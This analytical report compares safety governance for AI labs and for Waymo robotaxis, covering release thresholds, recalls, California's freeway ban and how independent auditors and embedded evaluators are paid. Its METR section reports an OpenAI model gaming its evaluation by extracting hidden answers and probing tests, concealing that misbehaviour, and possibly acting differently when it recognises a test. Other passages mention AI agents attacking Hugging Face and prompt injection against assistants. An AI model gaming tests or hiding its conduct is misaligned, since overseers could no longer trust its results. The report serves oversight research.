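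On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would postpone pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, from November to January. The company says the delay had nothing to do with an incident. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company first wants to protect its models better against theft and raise its standards for their behaviour. The company is moving dozens of staff from model development to security and monitoring, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

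Anthropic's shares rose 8% that day, so investors do not always punish a company for waiting. In the older study of 101 companies, share prices fell on average after product delays. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and delaying the start of training leaves all the current products on sale.

The decision also suggests that developers can slow down before something goes wrong, although the summer's incidents were still recent. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before the listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. The framework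 could matter more than another company policy if it leads to rules that also bind rivals.

### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

A threshold works best if the company sets it before anyone knows the results. OpenAI had defined its Critical level for cybersecurity by April 2025, more than a year before it tested Astra. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it announced a partial pause within a day. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy, and good user ratings outweighed the testers' unease. This suggests that a company is more likely to act on testers' concerns when they are tied to a written threshold. But these are only two cases from one company, and the Hugging Face attack had already made OpenAI more cautious by August.

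Publishing the pass mark should make it harder for a company to lower it quietly. The evidence for this is weaker, because Anthropic loosened a public pledge anyway, though critics noticed and Amodei had to defend the company's record.

There is also some evidence for the authority to stop, particularly when an outsider holds it. For example, Waymo's own Safety Board could not overrule the freeway ban from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Under rules California approved in April 2026, the department can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. A regulator may be more willing to impose limits like these than to suspend a whole service.

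OpenAI's monitoring system now sends its most urgent alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, rather than on the safety team.

OpenAI published that rule in August, but the run on 20 September continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm. If the alert was in the most urgent category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes an order to stop much more effective, but the system still depends on someone giving the order.

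### Safeguards that rest mostly on argument

Testers who report to the head of a product may find it hard to recommend a delay. A separate reporting line is therefore sensible, but most of the evidence for it comes from organisations that lacked one. For example, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and several of the Chinese testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues gave way to managers. These cases do not show how much a separate line would have helped.

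Accounts of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 credit OpenAI's researchers and its head of safety systems, rather than the board committee outside management. The decision shows that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes listen to their own staff. Whether they do may depend more on who the leaders are, and on what happened the month before, than on the company's formal structure.

A company cannot reduce a minimum test mileage to meet a launch date. The minimum also applies to every competitor, so nobody gains by skipping it. California now requires a manufacturer to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare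 a safety case.

Driving 50,000 miles provides little evidence that a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would cover that distance in 20 hours, and they require 78 times that distance to assess safety by reported injuries. Even a car that injured people ten times as often as human drivers would have about a 68% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a reported injury.

The mileage requirement is more useful for exposing a car that fails often. At Uber's target of 13 miles between interventions, a car would need over 3,800 interventions to complete the first phase, which a regulator would almost certainly notice. But test driving also puts the public at risk, as the death of Elaine Herzberg showed, so raising the minimum to several million miles would not necessarily make people safer. The mileage is also only a condition for getting a permit, so it does not guarantee any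 testing of later software updates.

A guaranteed minimum test time could cover those updates, but neither Waymo's published criteria nor OpenAI's framework includes one. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and adds slower expert studies when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence.

A minimum testing period is meant to give people time to follow up on odd results, which OpenAI's testers lacked when they had only days. It could easily become a formality, though, if a company started the period on an early version or let it run while nobody was testing. The rule would work better if the period started only when the release candidate was final and restarted after any major change. A company would then have less reason to make risky changes just before a launch, but it might also put off a small safety fix to avoid restarting the period.

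## Watching the product after release and proving that a fix works

A company learns whether its pre-release tests correctly predicted a product's behavior only when people use the product. It can limit the damage from faults by releasing slowly, sorting incidents quickly, restoring an older version or, with vehicles, issuing a recall. Waymo's trouble with school buses in 2025 shows how these measures work together and how a fault can get past several of them.

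### An update that made the cars worse

Waymo released new driverless software on 20 August 2025 and had installed it widely by mid-September. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. An older feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes classified a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

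Regression tests are meant to catch this sort of fault, but they have to run long enough. A test that ended as soon as the taxi stopped for the bus would have missed the fault.

A staged rollout can also expose faults that no tester thought of, because the cars meet real traffic, but it is poor at finding rare ones. If, for example, one school bus encounter in 1,000 goes wrong and the first cars with the update meet 200 buses between them, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 18%. The first failure that Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, after the wide release. A staged rollout of the ChatGPT assistant has a further weakness, because attackers have little reason to study a version that only 1% of users have.

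Waymo found the September failure through its own monitoring; it had not led to a police citation. Incident triage means sorting failures by how much harm they could cause and how often they are likely to recur, then deciding how fast to act. Waymo gives this job to a Field Safety Committee. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in school-bus incidents, and on 30 October the committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. After what Waymo calls "successful validation", the company installed the fix in stages from 5 to 17 November.

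Waymo could also have considered a rollback, restoring an earlier version as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback is often the fastest remedy if the earlier version doesn't have the fault. It would probably have worked here, because the behaviour appeared only with the August software, but it would also have removed any improvements in the update. Police issued 12 citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, and an early rollback might have prevented some of them.

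Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, over three weeks after it had finished installing the fix. The recall was still useful because it put the cause, the dates and the remedy on the public record, where the regulator could check them against later events.

NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo taxis on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents of taxis passing school buses had come after the fix. The fix may not work, or the taxis may also pass school buses for reasons it doesn't address. Some evidence supports the second explanation. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that school officials in Austin and Atlanta knew of 26 incidents between them by 5 December 2025. That is more than twice the number of citations Waymo linked to the fault, although some incidents may never have led to a citation.

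Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and police can only cite violations that somebody notices.

### Failures that never become crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. One such report prompted the agency to investigate the collision with a child in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). But when a taxi passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there is no crash to report. The agency opened its first school-bus investigation because of media coverage, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

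Journalists and passengers find some problems that crash reports miss. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN analysis from June 2026 that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo replied that the incidents were largely isolated. Waymo provides over half a million rides a week, so hundreds of incidents could still be rare, but collecting them can reveal a pattern before anyone gets hurt.

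A single incident can be enough to justify action. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed but did not stop, and the flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo restricted its service the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's restrictions as an interim remedy. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood while it worked on a permanent fix. Restricting the operational design domain is much quicker than writing and testing new software, but the company has to predict where the danger will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its taxis were entering flooded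 streets, so the first restrictions may have been too narrow.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo introduced freeway driving in stages. Its cars first drove on freeways with a safety driver, and from 2024 they carried employees in Phoenix without one. The company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*. By autumn 2026 it offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

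| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which taxis drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews them and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven taxis drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
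| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| Late July | Freeway rides gradually return |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating conditions to reduce exposure to freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo's freeway service is suspended nationwide |
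| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

The events up to June come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. Waymo also mentions "other events" there, so the 13 incidents in April and May are a minimum. The recall covered only vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver, although some press reports say it covered the whole fleet. The recall's date varies between documents. Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June, NHTSA (2026) gives 12 June as the date of the company's report, and the NHTSA form is dated 17 June. Waymo amended the recall on 2 July, after installing the fix.

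The amended filing dates the start of Waymo's return to freeways to 25 June, a month earlier than the press does. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost and therefore a weaker source, dates the return in the first city, Phoenix, to 29 July. Waymo may have started in June without paying passengers, which would make both dates correct, but none of these sources confirms this.

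The autumn counts come from press accounts of the November filing, mainly *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) also gives a total of 11 and adds the change on 6 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives 5 November, not the 9th, as the date of the closure that three taxis entered on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The two dates could refer to separate events, in which case the first is presumably among the eight.

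#### What Waymo changed, and how it tested the change

Waymo had no obvious earlier version to go back to in May, because the recall covered systems produced since March 2022, so it had to keep the cars off freeways while it wrote new software. The update was meant to improve how the cars recognised construction zones and to make them give those zones more weight against other hazards. Waymo also let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered a zone.

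The filing gives almost no information about the tests. It doesn't give the number of simulated or real closures, describe how varied they were or include a pass mark. Waymo's usual readiness review applies to safety-relevant updates, so the fix presumably went through it. Installation began 29 days after the May incidents, which is fairly quick, but nothing in the filings shows that lost revenue hurried the work.

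One part of the update may have been too narrow. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected a possible construction zone. On 6 November, a taxi on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block its path with their cars. If the taxi had not detected a possible construction zone, the improvement would not have applied.

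#### The ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. It noted that the latest incidents happened after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban on the service also covers driverless testing, though Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

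Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Under the November recall, the interim remedy keeps the cars off freeways. The recall did not take them off other roads, despite headlines suggesting that Waymo had withdrawn 4,500 taxis.

Waymo had by then tried three remedies: the operational changes in April, the new software in June and the narrower operating conditions on 6 November. Incidents followed each of them, within three days in the last case, so they clearly did not solve the problem. They may still have helped. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, but the cars may have met many more closures in the autumn. Without the number of closures, nobody can tell whether the failure rate fell.

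### How many closed lanes would show that a fix works

Suppose that one closed-lane encounter in 1,000 went wrong before the fix, and that Waymo wants to show that the rate is now below one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Fewer encounters show much less:

| Encounters without a failure | Chance of this result if the fix did nothing | Failure rate that the result can rule out |
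|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | Above 1 in 170 |
| 3,000 | 5% | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Practically zero | Above 1 in 10,000 |

A few weeks without a failure after a fix can therefore be misleading. If the fleet encounters 200 closed lanes a day, it will encounter 500 in two and a half days, and a fix that did nothing would usually look successful at that point. Reaching 30,000 would take five months. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, which would take nearly three more months.

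All these numbers are invented, and nobody outside Waymo can replace them with real ones unless the company publishes how many closures its cars encounter. The press counts of autumn incidents also start on 1 October, so they don't show whether there were any in August or September.

Collecting all 30,000 on public roads without a driver would be reckless, because if the fix did nothing, the cars would enter about 30 closed lanes, possibly with people working in them. Waymo can get much of the evidence from simulation and from supervised driving, where a specialist can take over and engineers can simulate what the car would have done without the takeover. It can replay the known incidents to check for the old fault, but it also needs to test the fix on many closures that the engineers didn't use when they wrote it.

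The first months back on the freeway should then confirm results the company already has. Waymo could also decide in advance that one entry into a closed lane will suspend freeway driving. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the first entry would come after about 1,000 encounters on average, so a bad fix would not stay in use for long. In the autumn, eight incidents had occurred by the day Waymo narrowed its operating conditions. An automatic suspension would sometimes be unnecessary, for example if a car crossed the cones to avoid a pile-up, but Waymo could lift it after a quick review.

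Before California lifts the ban, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News. The reported conditions don't specify a failure rate or number of encounters. This lets the department consider different kinds of evidence, but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

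Even if an assistant read 30,000 web pages without harm, that would be poor evidence that a fix for prompt injection works, because attackers will change their instructions once the old ones stop working. The developer therefore has to keep testing the fix with new attacks.

### A good crash record and an imminent hazard

By Waymo's own account, its taxis have far fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers do, including 93% fewer that injure pedestrians over the 270 million miles to June 2026.

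These figures have limits. Waymo published them itself, and such comparisons depend on comparing similar roads and estimating how many minor crashes go unreported. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software makes firm conclusions difficult. The figures also end before the autumn, when the taxis entered closed lanes again.

Raw crash counts can make Waymo look worse than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. A high share is to be expected, since Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the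 road, but that its crash rate per mile is falling.

Waymo's taxis can have a good overall safety record and still pose a serious hazard on freeways, because closed lanes are a tiny part of their driving. At half a million rides a week, Waymo provided nearly 3 million rides between 1 October and 9 November, or about 260,000 for each closed-lane incident. Even if some of those incidents had injured people, the overall injury rate would barely have changed. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance and Waymo's taxis would injure 18. If closed-lane incidents injured two more, the taxis would injure 80% fewer people than human drivers instead of 82% fewer.

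Crash statistics also count only past harm, but the department has to consider what could happen next. None of the 24 known incidents injured anyone, but even if they had been independent, so few incidents could not rule out injuries in as many as 12% of such cases. Seven happened on the same day, so they were not independent, and thelack of injuries is weaker evidence of safety than the 12% figure suggests.

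Passengers and other drivers benefit most from a lower crash rate, while construction workers face a car travelling at speed in a lane they expect to be empty. Infobae reports that unions and road workers' associations have renewed their warnings because eye contact between workers and drivers often prevents accidents. Passengers can also be in danger. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he remembered telling his fiancée they were going to die when his Waymo taxi sped up in a construction zone in May and police chased it.

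A freeway ban could still make people less safe overall if Waymo's taxis are much safer than human drivers on the rest of the freeway and passengers go back to driving themselves. Waymo's published comparison uses surface streets, so it can't settle the question. Given that uncertainty, California's decision seems reasonable. The state stopped the service where the cars had repeatedly failed and left it running on surface streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

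## Independent audits: what auditors check and who pays them

Before California lifts its freeway ban, somebody has to judge whether Waymo's evidence is good enough. An outside auditor could help, depending on what the auditor checks. In a process audit, the auditor reads Waymo's procedure for approving a software update and asks staff to show that they followed it. In a performance audit, the auditor tests whether a car with the update stays out of a closed lane. Waymo could pass the process audit and fail the performance audit, because staff can follow a procedure carefully and still release software that doesn't work.

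### Three reviews of Waymo

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has reviewed three of Waymo's programmes. Waymo announced the first result in 2024 and the other two after months-long audits in 2025.

| Programme | What TÜV SÜD examined | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services (2024) | Procedures for dealing with police, fire and ambulance crews, and some tests on a closed course | AVSC-I-01-2024 |
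| Safety case (2025) | Policies for making claims and finding evidence, with staff interviews | AVSC guidance on assessing safety cases, and ISO 15026-2 |
| Remote assistance (2025) | Training and daily practice, with a site visit of several days | AVSC guidance on remote assistance |

The 2024 review came closest to a performance audit. TÜV SÜD took part in tests on the closed course and confirmed that the car could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene. Waymo doesn't give the number of tests, and a small number could miss errors. If there were 20, a car that misread officers 5% of the time would still have had about a 36% chance of passing them all.

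The safety-case audit was probably less searching than it sounds. TÜV SÜD apparently used SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025), which is meant to help people judge whether a company's safety arguments are credible and well supported. But Waymo says the audit covered the company's processes for managing and assessing its safety case. TÜV SÜD therefore seems to have checked how Waymo judges its own evidence, without judging for itself whether, say, the taxis recognise lane closures.

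Waymo's announcements state that each programme passed. They list no weaknesses, recommendations or disagreements, although auditors would normally find something to improve in an audit lasting several months.

Self-driving companies also help write the standards. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) is an industry group that has listed Waymo among its members. According to SAE Update (2024), all members must agree before the group publishes a best practice, so each can block a requirement it would struggle to meet. In a letter posted by US Senator Ed Markey's office, Aurora, another self-driving company, said that it had "led the charge" on definitions for remote assistance and that its own remote assistance conforms to the resulting document. It makes sense to involve the companies because they know more about remote assistance than almost anyone else, but meeting a standard they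 helped write is weaker evidence than meeting one written by a regulator.

### Why a pass said little about closed lanes

None of the three reviews tested how the taxis drive through freeway roadworks. TÜV SÜD finished the 2025 audits before Waymo wrote the software it installed in June 2026, so the results of a roadworks test in those audits could not have applied to that version.

Police stops are a harder case, because the 2024 review did include officers' hand signals. According to AVSC (2024), the standard behind that review clarifies the main kinds of interaction that developers can expect with emergency crews. A company can prepare for all of these, train thousands of officers, and still release software that fails to retain an officer's instructions when its view of the officer is briefly blocked. That fault led to one of Waymo's recalls two years later. The review could not guarantee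 how later software would behave, so the fault doesn't show that TÜV SÜD did its job badly.

A different process audit might have been more useful. An auditor could have asked how Waymo decides that a repair has worked and how many closed-lane incidents it will accept before taking its cars off the freeway.

In a performance audit of the same problem, the auditor would choose closures that Waymo's engineers had not seen, test the current release candidate on them, and publish the number of trials and failures. The auditor could do much of the testing in simulation, with some runs on a track to check the simulator. The auditor would have to repeat the work after every relevant update, which is expensive and probably one reason companies prefer process audits.

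### An outside test of an AI model

For AI models, outsiders more often test the product itself. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version and to another that OpenAI called "railfree". METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users can't see, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its safety claims. METR doesn't state how much time it had.

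METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of software task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted those attempts:

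| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared. METR had to rely on OpenAI's results where its own tests had failed, so its conclusion is less independent than it looks.

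METR's finding about cheating is more valuable. METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents itself. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices small deceptions is more likely to notice large ones. But it warned that later models that appear better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems to determine whether this has happened, and can't do so by testing only the finished model.

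METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says both sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. METR had accepted the same approval requirement for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. I see no reason to doubt METR's account, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

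To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood to work on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They wrote in their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is very useful to readers, and an auditor could include one in any report with almost no effort.

### When the company being audited pays

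An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract, and a reputation for harshness may put off other clients. Waymo doesn't say who paid TÜV SÜD, but companies usually commission such reviews themselves.

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays auditors comes from a study of factory pollution in India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator.

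The existing system had strict rules. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

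The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to the factory at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees whatever the result.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
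4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Misreporting was especially bad for soot and other airborne particles, with auditors reporting 7% of readings above the limit and the back-checks finding 59%. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would look acceptable without looking suspiciously good.

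The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from firms behaving differently when their pay no longer depended on pleasing the factory, not only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few control factories with extremely high readings account for part of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the average reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard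 deviations, although they had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced them together. But the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect their pay, so that change probably helped.

### What carries over to AI

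Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But the incentive they studied is general, and a company selling AI has at least as much to gain from a lenient auditor as a textile plant does.

Back-checks would be fairly easy to copy. Suppose an auditor reports that hidden instructions fool a browser assistant in 0.5% of attempts. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the product, without telling the auditor which ones. If the second team gets 5%, somebody has to explain the difference. The auditor may still have been honest, because AI test results depend on the tester's skill far more than pollution measurements do, as Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker showed. A back-check should therefore repeat the original attacks to see whether the auditor reported them honestly, and add new ones to see whether the auditor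 tried hard enough.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some have worked closely with the developers for years. A regulator could start with products that more firms can test, such as customer-service chatbots.

Pooled payment would also need someone to collect the money. A fee on each robotaxi permit or each large AI developer would work, as long as the developer could not withhold it after a bad report. However, an evaluator isn't fully independent of a company just because the company doesn't pay it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. A company that disliked a report could give METR less access next time.

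The pollution results also depended on a regulator that acted on what it learned. About 10% of the factories had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the study. An honest audit of an AI product is likely to change much less if the company can launch despite a bad result.

### Whether developers can evaluate themselves

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers are "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety by evaluating themselves. It gives three reasons. A developer wants to launch, so it designs its tests to confirm that the product is ready. Its red team is mostly adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. It also tests mostly before release, although some harms build up over months of use.

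Williams and Scurrell illustrate the second problem with a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. An adult tester would recognise the danger and might never think to check whether a child would follow the instruction. Williams and Scurrell were both members of OpenAI's network of outside red teamers, so they have some direct experience of such testing.

Developers can find serious faults in their own products. OpenAI's own tests found the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Waymo's own monitoring found the first known school-bus failure after the August 2025 update, so "structurally incapable" is too strong. The more convincing argument for independent audits is that nobody outside can tell whether a developer has looked properly, or what it found and decided to accept.

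Independence wouldn't solve all three problems either. An outside team of young security researchers would overlook the same child, which is why Williams and Scurrell also want psychologists and specialists in ageing on the teams. They accept that companies may capture outside evaluators and suggest rotating them, as some financial auditing rules require. But auditors in Gujarat falsified their reports despite a three-year limit, so back-checks and a different source of pay look more promising.

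The main objection to relying on outsiders is that they know too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the greatest danger may have passed, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so long before an outsider testing a finished product could have noticed. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models and how its staff respond to alarms. And a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

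Apollo hopes to do this kind of work and sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument still seems right, and it supports giving outsiders more access rather than leaving evaluation to the developers. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

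Lack of expertise is harder to fix because the people who understand a new model best usually work for the company that built it. An evaluator who hires them away gains their knowledge, but they may also bring friendships and assumptions from their old job. Each additional person with deep access also increases the risk that a model or a secret will leak.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" would watch training, talk to staff and see how the company makes decisions, so they could carry out a process audit and a performance audit together. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings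 have little influence on decisions.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a large consulting company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and Accenture clearly does not meet that condition. It may still do careful work, but the arrangement is close to the one that produced false reports in Gujarat, and a harsh report could also endanger a much larger business relationship. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would be a considerable improvement.

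OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible choices and welcomes the work. But he concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

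Formal access is also worth less to auditors if staff are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. A written rule on what employees may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluation starts, would make such disputes less likely.

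### Audit duties in law

Hosting the embedded evaluators and following the White House accord are both voluntary. The accord encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the law does not require them to follow it.

New York City has had a binding audit rule since 2023, though for a much narrower product. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. This is a performance audit, in which the auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

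Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked for these summaries at 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because the rule covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. A law on testing AI agents could fail in the same way if each company decided whether its product counted as an agent.

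Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This shows that a public inspector can also miss a lot, even with no financial reason to do so.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for developers that have searched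 for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help create more of them.

The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Williams and Scurrell expected them in August 2026, but the first will now apply from December 2027.

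## What published audits do to public and staff trust

New York City's law on hiring tools sets no pass mark, so it relies on publication to make a bad result matter. Publication could push a company to fix its product, change how far the public trusts the company, or change what its own staff believe and report. These effects don't have to occur together, since a company can fix a fault its customers never hear about or win their trust without fixing anything.

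### Whether companies fix what an audit exposes

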